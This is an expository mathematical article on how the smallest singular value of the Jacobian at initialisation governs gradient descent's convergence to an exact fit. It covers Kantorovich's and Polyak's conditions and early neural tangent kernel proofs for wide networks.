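# The smallest singular value of the Jacobian at initialisation and the convergence of training to interpolation

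## The Jacobian and the parameter change needed to fit the data

The smallest singular value of the Jacobian measures how readily small changes in a model's parameters can correct its errors on the training data. One can compute it from the gradients of the model's predictions before training starts. If it is large enough, relative to the initial error and to how fast those gradients change as the parameters move, gradient descent provably drives the training error to zero, and the parameters end up close to where they began. Conditions of this kind go back to work on nonlinear equations in the 1940s and reappeared in 2018 in proofs about neural networks. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a positive lower bound on this singular value as a standard assumption in the analysis of wide networks.

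A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training usually starts from random parameters and changes them step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples. The error is not a convex function of the parameters, so training can stall at a point where the fit is still poor. In practice, large networks often reach a near-perfect fit. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, count this among the major surprises of the field and conjecture that the problem becomes easy once the model has enough parameters for its number of examples. Even with many parameters, however, the gradients for different examples may point in almost the same direction, which makes the smallest singular value of the Jacobian small.

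### Residuals, gradients and singular values

A model with p parameters, collected in a vector θ, turns an input x into a prediction f(x; θ), here a single number. The training set has n inputs with n labels. Write f(θ) for the vector of the n predictions and y for the vector of labels. The residual is the difference r(θ) = y − f(θ), and r₀ stands for its length at the starting point θ₀. Interpolation means an exact fit, with residual zero. Training on squared error means reducing the loss

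ℓ(θ) = ½‖y − f(θ)‖².

Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple η of the loss gradient from θ. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which θ moves along a smooth curve. Most of the algebra is shorter for gradient flow.

The Jacobian J is the n-by-p matrix whose row i is the gradient of the i-th prediction with respect to the parameters. (The derivative with respect to the input is often also called the Jacobian, but it isn't used here.) A small parameter change Δ changes the predictions by about JΔ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is −Jᵀr, so gradient flow obeys dθ/dt = Jᵀr. The parameters therefore move along a sum of the n rows of J, each weighted by the error on its example.

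*Singular Value Decomposition*, by Boyd and Lall, describes a matrix as mapping the ball of radius one to an ellipsoid whose semiaxis lengths are the singular values. For the Jacobian of a model with p ≥ n, the ball contains all parameter changes of length at most one, and the ellipsoid contains the resulting changes in the n predictions, to first order. The length of the shortest semiaxis is the smallest singular value, σ_min. When σ_min is zero, the ellipsoid is flat, and the Jacobian maps no parameter change to certain changes in the predictions.

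The smallest singular value σ_min is also the smallest length that Jᵀu can have when u is a vector of n numbers with length one. Since Jᵀu is the combination of the n gradients with weights u, σ_min is zero exactly when the gradients are linearly dependent. Each gradient is a vector of p numbers, and more than p such vectors are always dependent, so σ_min can be positive only if p is at least n. A model with p greater than n is called overparameterised, but its σ_min can still be zero. For example, if the same input occurs twice in the training set, two rows of J are equal however large p is.

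Much of the literature works with the tangent kernel matrix K = JJᵀ, whose (i, j) entry is the inner product of gradients i and j. Because uᵀKu = ‖Jᵀu‖², the smallest eigenvalue of K is σ_min squared. The p by p matrix JᵀJ has the same positive eigenvalues, which causes some confusion over names. For instance, in *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows*, Zheng, Wang and Yang (2026) use p parameters to fit functions in a possibly infinite-dimensional space, and assume that the p columns of the derivative are independent. The smallest singular value taken from JᵀJ is then positive, but the model can reach only a p-dimensional surface of functions, and most targets lie off it. Below, σ_min always refers to the n gradients.

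### The linear model

Suppose J is constant, so that f(θ) = f(θ₀) + J(θ − θ₀). Linear regression has this form, with the inputs as the rows of J. We solve this case completely because the first-order approximation of any smooth model around its starting point also has this form.

An exact fit requires a change Δ with JΔ = r(θ₀). If p exceeds n and the rows are independent, there are infinitely many. One of them is

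Δ* = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ r(θ₀) = J⁺ r(θ₀),

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. The lecture slides in Stanford University's *Least-norm solutions of underdetermined equations* contain a short proof that no solution is shorter. Any other solution Δ satisfies J(Δ − Δ*) = 0, hence

(Δ − Δ*)ᵀΔ* = (J(Δ − Δ*))ᵀ K⁻¹ r(θ₀) = 0.

The two vectors are perpendicular, and Pythagoras gives ‖Δ‖² = ‖Δ*‖² + ‖Δ − Δ*‖².

How long is Δ*? Boyd (2012), in *SVD Applications*, writes the pseudoinverse as VΣ⁻¹Uᵀ for a matrix UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of unit length and Σ is diagonal and holds the singular values. In words: split the residual into its components c₁, …, c_n along the columns of U, and divide each component by its singular value. Therefore

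‖Δ*‖² = c₁²/σ₁² + … + c_n²/σ_n².

The squares of the components add up to r₀², so ‖Δ*‖ is at least r₀/σ_max and at most r₀/σ_min, where σ_max is the largest singular value. It equals r₀/σ_min when the whole residual lies along the direction corresponding to σ_min. Real labels may never produce this residual, but a guarantee that covers every label vector has to allow for it. In *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018) prove a lower bound of the form r₀/σ_max for nonlinear models as well, and they use a linear regression problem to show that the upper bound cannot be improved in general.

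Gradient flow ends at exactly this Δ*. Inserting dθ/dt = Jᵀr into the definition of the residual gives dr/dt = −Kr, whose solution is r(t) = e^(−Kt) r(θ₀). The component along the i-th column of U decays as e^(−σᵢ²t), so the smallest singular value sets the slowest rate. Integrating the motion of the parameters gives

θ(t) − θ₀ = JᵀK⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt)) r(θ₀),

which tends to JᵀK⁻¹r(θ₀) = Δ*. There is also a geometric reason. The velocity Jᵀr is always a combination of the rows of J, so the parameters never drift along directions that leave the training predictions unchanged. Gradient descent ends at the same point if the step size η is at most 1/σ_max²; each step multiplies the residual by I − ηK and so shrinks it at least by the factor 1 − ησ_min².

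Δ* is also the limit, as μ goes to zero, of the minimiser of ‖JΔ − r(θ₀)‖² + μ‖Δ‖². This penalty is on the distance from θ₀. Whittle and colleagues point out that the more usual penalty, on the size of θ, selects the same solution only when θ₀ = 0.

Two inequalities from this calculation still hold when J is not constant. First, ‖Jᵀr‖ ≥ σ_min‖r‖, so the squared norm of the loss gradient is at least 2σ_min² times the loss. This is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, and while it holds, the loss decreases at least as fast as e^(−2σ_min²t). Second, the norm of the residual falls at the rate ‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖, which is at least σ_min‖Jᵀr‖. Since ‖Jᵀr‖ is the speed of the parameters, the total length of their path is at most r₀/σ_min.

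If σ_min is zero, some nonzero u satisfies Jᵀu = 0. Then uᵀr has derivative −uᵀJJᵀr = 0, so it keeps its initial value. In this case, the error approaches zero exactly when the labels make uᵀr(θ₀) = 0 for every such u. So gradient flow approaches zero error for every label vector if and only if σ_min is positive.

Lyu (2026), in *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs*, produced this failure in trained networks. The networks are trained to satisfy differential equations and boundary conditions, so each row of J corresponds to one constraint. In one experiment, three constraints satisfy an exact linear relation. Lyu trained once on a target compatible with this relation and once on the same target displaced along u. Because Jᵀu = 0, the displacement does not affect the gradient, and both runs follow the same parameter path. The loss fell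 towards zero on the compatible target and towards 0.0625 on the displaced one, and the two losses differed by 0.0625 at every saved checkpoint, up to rounding.

### Two nearly parallel gradients

Suppose two training examples have gradients of length one and inner product 0.99, so the angle between the gradients is about 8 degrees. Then K has ones on its diagonal and 0.99 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1.99, in the direction (1, 1), and 0.01, in the direction (1, −1), so the singular values of J are about 1.41 and 0.1.

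If the model predicts one unit too low on both examples, the residual is (1, 1), of length 1.41. The shortest correction is about 0.50 times the sum of the two gradients. Its length is the residual's length divided by the larger singular value, 1.41/1.41, or about 1.00. Moving along either gradient raises both predictions, and both need to rise.

Now let the first prediction be one unit too low and the second one unit too high. The residual (1, −1) has the same length, but the shortest correction is 100 times the difference of the gradients, and its length is 1.41/0.1, about 14.1. Nearly every parameter change that raises the first prediction also raises the second, and a change can move the two apart only through the small difference between their gradients. Even the residual (1, 0), an error on the first example alone, needs a change of about 7.1, because half of its squared length lies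 in the direction (1, −1).

| Residual | Shortest change that fits | Time for gradient flow to remove 99% of the residual |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 2.3 |
| (1, −1) | 14.1 | 461 |

Gradient descent with the largest step size allowed above, 1/1.99, removes the residual (1, 1) in one step but takes over 900 steps to remove 99% of the residual (1, −1).

Lyu ran a comparable experiment with pairs of constraints, replacing the second constraint with a rescaled sum of the first and ε times the second, for ε equal to 1, 0.1 and 0.01. As ε decreased, the two rows stayed independent, but the ratio of the smallest to the largest eigenvalue of K shrank. In networks with 16,384 hidden units, on what Lyu calls the contrast target, each reduction of ε left a larger share of the loss at the end of training in all six families of constraints. Independence of the rows is therefore only weak evidence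 that a finite training run will bring the loss close to zero.

### Normalisation

The value 0.1 was easy to interpret because both gradients had length one. In general, gradients have other lengths. Multiplying J by a constant also multiplies σ_min by that constant, and authors put such constants in different places.

Width is the first source of them. Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units,

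f(x; θ) = a · Σⱼ bⱼ φ(wⱼ · x),

where φ is a fixed nonlinear function, the bⱼ are fixed signs and training adjusts the weight vectors wⱼ. The gradient with respect to wⱼ is a bⱼ φ′(wⱼ · x) x, so the squared length of a row of J is a²‖x‖² times a sum of m terms. With a = 1 the typical σ_min of a wide random network grows as √m. With a = 1/m it shrinks as 1/√m. The choice a = 1/√m keeps it steady, and K then approaches a fixed matrix, the limiting kernel, as m grows.

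σ_min also depends on the length of the inputs. If φ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, then φ′ depends only on the sign of its argument, so doubling every input doubles J. Inputs with d independent coordinates of unit variance have length about √d, so scaling them to length one divides σ_min by about √d.

The sample size n enters through the scaling of the loss. Bartlett and colleagues divide the squared error by 2n, which leaves J unchanged but slows the residual equation to dr/dt = −Kr/n. Lyu allows a factor of 1/√n on both the rows of J and the targets, which divides σ_min by √n. Whittle and colleagues put no factor in front of the squared error, so the equation is dr/dt = −2Kr. A constant in front of the loss changes how fast gradient flow moves but not the path it follows.

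The initial weights matter too. *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar, 2021) gives bounds for deep ReLU networks that include all these scales. For one hidden layer, with both layers trained, inputs of length about √d, and m at least d and large compared with n, the bounds imply the following orders of magnitude.

| Convention | Order of σ_min | With d = 100, m = 10,000 |
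|---|---|---|
| Weights of variance 1, no further factor | √(dm) | 1,000 |
| Weights of variance 1, K multiplied by 2/m | √d | 10 |
| Weights of variance 2/(number of inputs to the layer), no further factor | √m | 100 |

The last column leaves out constants, but it shows that the same architecture can have a smallest singular value of 10 or 1,000, depending on the convention. A normalised Jacobian is J divided by a factor that keeps its rows or entries at constant size as width, sample size or input dimension grows. No factor is standard, so a value of σ_min has no meaning unless the factor is given too.

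### Rescaling the parameters and the output

For nonlinear models the useful quantity is a ratio. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian, the largest change in J per unit of change in the parameters, with changes in J measured in operator norm (the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector). Let σ₀ be the smallest singular value at θ₀. In the linear approximation the parameters need to move at most r₀/σ₀. Over that distance J can change by Lr₀/σ₀, and σ_min can fall by no more than J changes. The gradients therefore remain independent if Lr₀/σ₀ is well below σ₀, which is to say if

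L·r₀/σ₀²

is small. In the version of Bartlett and colleagues a value below 1/4 is enough for gradient flow to reach interpolation.

Measure all the parameters in a new unit, writing θ = cφ. The derivative with respect to φ is c times as large, so σ₀ becomes cσ₀. L becomes c²L, since J itself has grown by c and one unit of φ is now c units of θ. The residual stays as it was, and the factors c² cancel. (They need not cancel if different parameters get different factors.)

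Multiplying the output by α while the labels stay fixed multiplies both σ₀ and L by α. In terms of the original σ₀ and L, the ratio becomes L·r₀/(ασ₀²), where r₀ is now the length of y − αf(θ₀). If the initial output is zero, r₀ does not change and the ratio falls as 1/α.

A model with one parameter and one example shows the difference. Let f(θ) = θ² − 1, with θ₀ = 1 and label −2. Then σ₀ = 2, L = 2 and r₀ = 2, so the ratio is 1. No θ fits the label, because θ² − 1 is never below −1. Substituting θ = 10φ changes only the parameter's units. It raises σ₀ to 20 and L to 200, so the ratio is still 1 and the label is still unreachable. Multiplying the original model's output by 10 also raises σ₀ to 20, but it produces a different model. L is then 20, the ratio is 0.1, and θ = √0.8 ≈ 0.89 fits the label exactly.

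Scaling the labels and the output by the same factor also leaves the ratio unchanged, so multiplying both the rows and the targets by 1/√n is harmless. The factor 1/√m in a network scales only the output, and changing it affects how the network trains.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that a large output scale α puts essentially any smooth model into the lazy regime, in which J barely changes and the model behaves like its linear approximation at θ₀, provided the initial output is close to zero. Otherwise r₀ grows with α and the ratio levels off. Bartlett and colleagues make the initial output exactly zero by pairing hidden units that have identical weights and opposite signs bⱼ, so that their contributions cancel. Chizat and colleagues' criterion for laziness has the largest singular value in its denominator, whereas the ratio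 above has the smallest, so the criterion can be tiny even for a model that cannot fit its data. For convergence to an exact fit of arbitrary labels, they too assume that σ₀ is positive, since no α makes a zero singular value positive.

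## Conditions at the starting point for solving nonlinear equations, 1948 to 1963

In *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021) treat an exact fit of the training data as a solution of n equations, f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ, in p unknown parameters. They point out that when p exceeds n, the solutions usually form a surface of dimension p − n, and that the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of a solution unless this surface is flat. Convex optimisation is therefore of little use even close to an exact fit. The theory of nonlinear equations had dealt with such problems long before and produced conditions that one can check at the starting point θ₀ without knowing whether a solution exists.

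### Kantorovich's theorem

Newton's method linearises the equations at the current point and moves to the solution of the resulting linear system. With as many unknowns as equations, the step is J⁻¹r. Deuflhard (2012), in *A Short History of Newton's Method*, recounts that Leonid Kantorovich could prove only linear convergence in 1939, where the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. In 1948 and 1949 he improved this to quadratic convergence, where the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step.

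The conditions of the Newton–Kantorovich theorem, as given in *Iterative process of order 2 without inverting the derivative* (2021), involve three numbers: a bound on the norm of J⁻¹ at the starting point, a bound on the length of the first Newton step, and a bound on the second derivative nearby. In the present notation one can take these to be 1/σ₀, r₀/σ₀ and L. Their product is

h = L·r₀/σ₀²,

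the ratio from the previous section. If h is at most 1/2, a solution exists, Newton's method converges to it, and its distance from θ₀ is at most

s* = (σ₀ − √(σ₀² − 2Lr₀)) / L.

This distance is close to r₀/σ₀ when h is small, as in the linear model, and rises to 2r₀/σ₀ at h = 1/2. The bound on the second derivative only has to hold within distance s* of θ₀. Kantorovich did not need to assume that J is invertible at other points, because this follows from J being invertible at θ₀ and the limit on how fast J changes.

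Ferreira and Svaiter (2012), in *Kantorovich's Theorem on Newton's Method*, prove the theorem by comparing the n equations with a single quadratic one. Up to a constant factor, it is

Ls²/2 − σ₀s + r₀ = 0,

and its smaller root is s*. Newton's method for this equation, started at s = 0, climbs steadily towards s*. Ferreira and Svaiter show that no Newton step for the full system is longer than the corresponding step for the quadratic, so the full iteration cannot travel further than s*. They also show that the solution is the only one within that distance. If h is below 1/2, convergence is quadratic; at exactly 1/2 the theorem guarantees only that each step at least halves the distance to the solution.

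When a model has more parameters than examples, its Jacobian J has no inverse and its solutions are rarely isolated, so the uniqueness claim must be dropped. Training also normally uses gradient steps, each of which takes much less computation than solving a linear system.

### Polyak's inequality

Boris Polyak's paper on gradient descent, *Gradient methods for minimizing functionals* (1963), contains a condition that fits this situation. Let F be a differentiable function with a lower bound, and let F* be its greatest lower bound. The condition is that for some μ > 0 and all θ,

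½‖∇F(θ)‖² ≥ μ(F(θ) − F*).

The gradient can therefore be small only where F is close to its lowest value, F*. No local minimum can lie above F*, because the gradient there would be zero. A function can satisfy the inequality without being convex, as θ² + 3 sin²θ does.

Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016) named the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*. Stanisław Łojasiewicz, also in 1963, had shown that every real-analytic function satisfies an inequality of this type near each critical point, possibly with a different exponent. Their retrospective, *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026), adds a third paper from 1963, in which Leżański used such a condition to prove linear convergence of gradient methods in infinite-dimensional spaces.

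Polyak's convergence result also needs a bound M on the Lipschitz constant of the gradient of F. A gradient step of size 1/M then lowers F by at least ‖∇F‖²/(2M), and by the inequality this is at least μ/M times F − F*. After N steps,

F(θ_N) − F* ≤ (1 − μ/M)^N (F(θ₀) − F*).

*Stopping Rules for Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Problems with Additive Noise* (Stonyakin, Kuruzov and Polyak, 2022) states this together with a bound of √(2M(F(θ₀) − F*))/μ on the distance from θ₀ to a solution. There is no need to assume that a minimum exists, since the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves that a function with these two properties attains its minimum and that gradient descent converges to a minimiser, though there may be others. Karimi and colleagues construct a two-parameter example in which a gradient step can lead away from the solution, although gradient descent still converges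 at a geometric rate.

For squared error, the squared norm of the loss gradient is at least 2σ_min² times the loss, as in the previous section. If σ_min² is at least μ at every θ, the loss therefore satisfies Polyak's inequality with constant μ and with zero in place of F*. Gradient descent then converges to an exact fit, provided that the gradient of the loss is also Lipschitz. The guarantee is very weak when σ_min is very small. According to Karimi and colleagues, Francis Bach objected in 2015 that the constant in the inequality can be so small that, for any reasonable number of steps, the guaranteed rate is worse than the sublinear rate known for all convex functions.

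A more serious limitation is that the inequality must hold everywhere. Karimi and colleagues note that the training losses of neural networks cannot satisfy it globally, because these networks generally have parameter values where the loss gradient is zero but the fit is still poor. They also report recent proofs that any infinitely differentiable function satisfying the inequality on the whole space becomes a linear least-squares problem after a smooth change of variables.

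However, the inequality only needs to hold in a large enough ball around the starting point. *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method* (Polyak and Tremba, 2017) proves such a theorem for p ≥ n. Suppose that J is Lipschitz in a ball of radius ρ around θ₀ and that σ_min is at least σ throughout the ball. If r₀ < σρ, a solution lies within r₀/σ of θ₀. Polyak and Tremba reach it by Newton steps that use the pseudoinverse of J and are shortened by a small factor.

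Gradient flow reaches an exact fit under the same condition. *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks* (Chatterjee, 2026) requires 4F(θ₀) < ρ²α, where F is a nonnegative function and α is the least value of ‖∇F‖²/F in the ball. For squared error, α is at least 2σ² and 4F(θ₀) is 2r₀², so r₀ < σρ is enough. By the path-length bound from the previous section, a path along which σ_min stays above σ has length at most r₀/σ, so it is too short to reach the edge of the ball. Chatterjee proves the corresponding result for gradient descent with sufficiently small steps.

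Applying these theorems requires a lower bound on σ_min at every point of a ball. Polyak and Tremba regard this as the main difficulty, since L is often fairly easy to estimate and σ is not. It is much easier to compute σ₀ at a single point and use L to bound σ_min around it.

### Following the path from the starting point

Suppose that J has Lipschitz constant L and that gradient flow starts at θ₀. Let s be the length of the path the parameters have travelled so far.

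A singular value cannot change by more than the operator norm of the change in the matrix. After a path of length s, the parameters are at most s away from θ₀, and J has changed by at most Ls. Hence

σ_min ≥ σ₀ − Ls.

The norm of the residual falls at a rate of at least σ_min times the speed of the parameters, as the previous section showed. Per unit of path length it therefore falls by at least σ_min, which is at least σ₀ − Ls. Adding up these decreases from 0 to s gives

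‖r‖ ≤ r₀ − σ₀s + Ls²/2,

as long as s is at most σ₀/L. The right-hand side is Kantorovich's quadratic. It is a parabola that starts at r₀, falls with initial slope −σ₀ and has its lowest point at s = σ₀/L, where its value is r₀ − σ₀²/(2L). It reaches zero exactly when

L·r₀ ≤ σ₀²/2,

and it does so first at s = s*. A norm cannot be negative, so the path can be no longer than s*.

If the inequality is strict, σ_min along the whole path is at least σ₀ − Ls* = √(σ₀² − 2Lr₀), which is positive. Polyak's inequality then holds along the path with constant σ₀² − 2Lr₀, and

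‖r(t)‖ ≤ r₀ e^(−(σ₀² − 2Lr₀)t).

At equality this exponent is zero, but the residual still tends to zero. The parabola is now (L/2)(σ₀/L − s)², so the lower bound on σ_min, L(σ₀/L − s), is at least √(2L‖r‖). Since ‖r‖ falls at a rate of at least σ_min²‖r‖, it falls at a rate of at least 2L‖r‖². Solving this differential inequality gives ‖r(t)‖ ≤ r₀/(1 + σ₀²t), which decreases like 1/t.

### The constant 1/4

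A simpler argument uses one lower bound for the whole path. Within a distance of σ₀/(2L) from the start, σ_min is at least σ₀/2. Each unit of path then removes at least σ₀/2 from the norm of the residual, so a path that stays in this ball has length at most 2r₀/σ₀. This is no more than the radius σ₀/(2L) if

L·r₀ ≤ σ₀²/4.

Under this condition, the parameters stay in the ball and the residual decays at least as fast as e^(−σ₀²t/4). Polyak and Tremba derive their second theorem this way, with a strict inequality and the same distance 2r₀/σ₀. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem for learning has the same constant.

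An older theorem, by Graves, also leads to the constant 1/4. Polyak and Tremba credit him with the pioneering result on equations with more unknowns than conditions. Graves compared the nonlinear map with a fixed matrix A in a ball of radius ρ. If A has smallest singular value μ, and the difference between the two maps has a Lipschitz constant C below μ, a solution exists whenever r₀ ≤ ρ(μ − C). With A = J(θ₀), one can take C = Lρ, and the condition becomes r₀ ≤ ρ(σ₀ − Lρ). Choosing ρ = σ₀/(2L) maximises the right-hand side and gives L·r₀ ≤ σ₀²/4.

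The factor of two can be seen in a plot of the lower bound σ₀ − Ls against s. The line and the two axes enclose a triangle with sides σ₀ and σ₀/L, and its area, σ₀²/(2L), is the largest initial residual that the path argument can handle. Replacing the line with a constant means fitting a rectangle under the line. The largest such rectangle has half the area of the triangle and height σ₀/2, so no other threshold for σ_min would do better.

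Where both arguments apply, the simpler one also gives weaker bounds. The table gives path lengths as multiples of r₀/σ₀ and decay rates of the residual as multiples of σ₀².

| L·r₀/σ₀² | Longest path, full argument | Decay rate, full argument | Longest path, simpler argument | Decay rate, simpler argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.17 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.25 |
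| 0.40 | 1.38 | 0.20 | no bound | no bound |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | like 1/t | no bound | no bound |

### One equation

Could a better argument replace 1/2 by something larger? Take a model with one parameter and one example,

f(θ) = θ − Lθ²/2,

starting from θ = 0, with a positive label y. The Jacobian is the single number 1 − Lθ, so σ₀ = 1, its Lipschitz constant is L, and r₀ = y. The condition is therefore y ≤ 1/(2L).

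The function f rises from zero to its maximum of 1/(2L) at θ = 1/L and then falls. Gradient flow moves right, and it approaches the solution if y is at most 1/(2L). If y is larger, it approaches θ = 1/L, where the Jacobian is zero, and the residual never falls below y − 1/(2L). With L = 1, training converges to θ = 0.8, which equals s*, when y = 0.48, but stalls at θ = 1 with a residual of 0.02 when y = 0.52. The constant 1/2 therefore cannot be improved in general. Adding parameters that have no effect on f gives the same result for p greater than n.

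In this example the larger labels have no solution. Suppose instead that f has slope |1 − Lθ| rather than 1 − Lθ. The Lipschitz constant of the slope is still L and the two functions agree up to θ = 1/L, but the new one rises again beyond that point and can fit every positive label. Gradient flow from zero still fails to fit the larger labels, because it slows down as it approaches θ = 1/L and never passes it.

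The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If y is negative in the original example, gradient flow moves left, where the Jacobian grows, and fits the label however large L·r₀ is. The calculation uses only the length of the residual, so it must also hold for the label that pushes the parameters towards the point where the Jacobian vanishes.

### Newton's method and gradient flow under the same constant

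Gradient flow thus has the same constant, quadratic and distance s* as Kantorovich's theorem, but it converges much more slowly than Newton's method. For L = 1 and y = 0.5, the Newton iterates are 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, halving the distance to the solution with each step. After ten steps the residual is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The residual of gradient flow at time t is 0.5/(1 + t), so it reaches the same value only when t is about a million.

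The condition in Kantorovich's theorem is also easier to satisfy when the residual points in a favourable direction. Ferreira and Svaiter use the length of the first Newton step, which can be much smaller than r₀/σ₀. For the two nearly parallel gradients of the previous section, in a model with two parameters and with residual (1, 1), the first Newton step has length 1.00, while r₀/σ₀ is 14.1. With σ₀ = 0.1, Kantorovich's condition then holds for L up to about 0.05, and the condition for gradient flow holds only up to about 0.0035.

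Newton's method corrects all components of the residual in the same proportion, whereas gradient flow corrects them at rates proportional to the squares of the singular values of J. As J changes, part of the residual can shift into a direction that gradient flow corrects slowly. The path calculation therefore uses σ_min throughout, whatever the direction of the residual.

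## The first convergence proofs for wide networks, 2016 to 2018

Large networks often reach zero training error although their loss is not convex. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues replaced the true labels with random ones, and the networks still fitted them exactly. The existence of solutions does not explain why gradient descent finds them. The conditions of the previous section would explain this if σ₀ is large enough at a random starting point and J changes slowly enough around it.

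### Small gradients and small errors

Xie, Liang and Song (2016), in *Diverse Neural Network Learns True Target Functions*, tied the training error to a smallest singular value. Their network is the one-hidden-layer network of the first section, with m ReLU units and output factor a = 1. What they call the extended feature matrix is Jᵀ. Their loss is the squared error divided by 2n, so its gradient is −Jᵀr/n, and therefore

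‖r‖ ≤ n‖∇ℓ‖/σ_min.

A point with zero gradient and positive σ_min is an exact fit. Soudry and Carmon had already shown, also in 2016, that zero gradient implies zero loss for all weights outside a set of measure zero. In practice, training stops when the gradient is small but not zero, and the error can still be large there if σ_min is tiny. Xie and colleagues wanted a lower bound on σ_min.

Xie and colleagues divided K by m, because K grows with the width in this convention, and split the result into two parts. The main part is the average matrix for weight vectors spread uniformly over all directions, and it depends only on the inputs. The rest is the deviation of K/m from this average. The smallest eigenvalue of K/m is at least that of the average matrix minus the norm of the deviation. If all m weight vectors were equal, for instance, J would have rank at most d, and σ_min would be zero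 whenever n exceeds d. To measure how evenly the weight vectors are spread, Xie and colleagues compared the share of units that respond to both inputs in a pair with the share expected under uniform weights. The discrepancy of the weights is the root mean square of this difference over random pairs.

Their theorem assumes inputs drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere, bounded labels, and a width m and input dimension d that both grow at least like n^β, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent β, between 0 and 1, describes how fast the eigenvalues of the average kernel decay. Under these assumptions, σ_min² is at least a constant times n for almost all choices of weights, and the loss is at most a constant times the squared gradient norm, which is Polyak's inequality on a large set of weights. The condition on d is very restrictive because the dimension of real inputs does not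 grow with the number of inputs.

The theorem does not show that gradient descent stays in the good set or reaches a small gradient. Xie and colleagues tested the first point numerically. They generated data from a network with 50 units and 50 input dimensions, trained networks of various widths for 5,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent (which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time), and computed the squared discrepancy of the trained weights. The squared discrepancy fell as the width m grew, somewhat more slowly than 1/m but faster than 1/√m. The weights stayed diverse in this experiment, but no one had yet explained why training should keep them diverse.

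### The tangent kernel and its limit

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, followed the predictions during training instead of the parameters. Their neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) extends the matrix K from the training set to any two inputs x and x′: it is the inner product of the two parameter gradients. It determines how gradient flow changes the prediction on a new input x:

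df(x)/dt = Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) rᵢ.

Θ is generally random at the start, because the weights are random, and it changes as they change. Jacot and colleagues draw all weights from the standard normal distribution and divide the sum entering each unit by the square root of the number of its terms. They prove that, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the initial Θ converges to a deterministic function that depends only on the nonlinearity φ, the depth and the variance of the initial weights. They also prove that Θ stays at this limit throughout any fixed period of training.

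In a network with one hidden layer of m units and output factor 1/√m, the kernel K can stay nearly constant while the predictions change. The gradient for each weight vector is of order 1/√m, so the vector moves by order 1/√m in a bounded time. Each entry of K is an average over the m units, and each term changes by only about 1/√m, so the average does too. A prediction is 1/√m times a sum of m terms. Each of these terms also changes by about 1/√m, but under gradient descent the changes add up instead of cancelling, so the prediction changes by an amount that does not shrink with m. Jacot and colleagues note the same pattern in deep networks, where the change in each hidden unit vanishes with width but the collective change does not.

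They compute the limit layer by layer. For one hidden layer without bias terms it is

Θ∞(x, x′) = (x · x′/d) E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] + E[φ(u)φ(v)],

where u and v are normal variables with mean zero, variances ‖x‖²/d and ‖x′‖²/d, and covariance x · x′/d. The first term comes from training the hidden weights and the second from training the output weights. For distinct inputs on the unit sphere and any Lipschitz φ that is not a polynomial, Jacot and colleagues prove that the resulting n-by-n matrix is positive definite, at every depth with at least one hidden layer.

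In the infinite-width limit, a network trained on squared error behaves like the linear model of the first section, with constant K and positive σ_min, and its residual tends to zero. But the theorem fixes a training time and then lets the width grow, so it doesn't give a finite width at which a network reaches an exact fit. The training result also assumes that φ has a bounded second derivative, which excludes ReLU, although Jacot and colleagues expected the result to hold without this assumption.

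### The kernel of a two-layer ReLU network

Du, Póczos and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, gave a proof for finite width. They studied the network

f(x; θ) = (1/√m) Σⱼ bⱼ φ(wⱼ · x)

with ReLU units, inputs of length one, random signs bⱼ and initial weights wⱼ drawn from the standard normal distribution. Such a network is called two-layer because it has a hidden layer and an output layer. Training changes only the hidden weights. (Training only the output weights would be a linear least-squares problem.)

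Call a unit active on an input x if w · x ≥ 0. The derivative φ′ is 1 for an active unit and 0 otherwise, so

Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ × (share of units active on both xᵢ and xⱼ).

As m grows, the share approaches the probability that a random weight vector is active on both inputs. Only the projection of w onto the plane containing xᵢ and xⱼ matters, and its direction is uniform. Each input is active for half of all directions. If the angle between the inputs is ψ, the two half-planes overlap in a wedge of angle π − ψ. The limiting kernel is therefore

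K∞ᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ (π − ψᵢⱼ)/(2π),

a formula that Xie and colleagues had already used for their average matrix.

Two unit inputs at an angle of 60 degrees have inner product 1/2, and a third of all weight vectors are active on both, so the off-diagonal entries of K∞ are 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The diagonal entries are 1/2. The eigenvalues are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, and the smallest singular value of J in the limit is √(1/3), about 0.58.

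If the inputs are moved closer together until their inner product is 0.99, as for the two gradients in the first section, the smaller eigenvalue of K in a linear model is 0.01, or 0.005 after halving K to match the diagonal of K∞. For the ReLU network, the smaller eigenvalue is about 0.027. The network separates the two inputs better because about one unit in 22 is active on only one of them. For a small angle ψ between the inputs, the smaller eigenvalue is roughly ψ/(2π) for K∞ and roughly ψ²/4 for the halved linear kernel.

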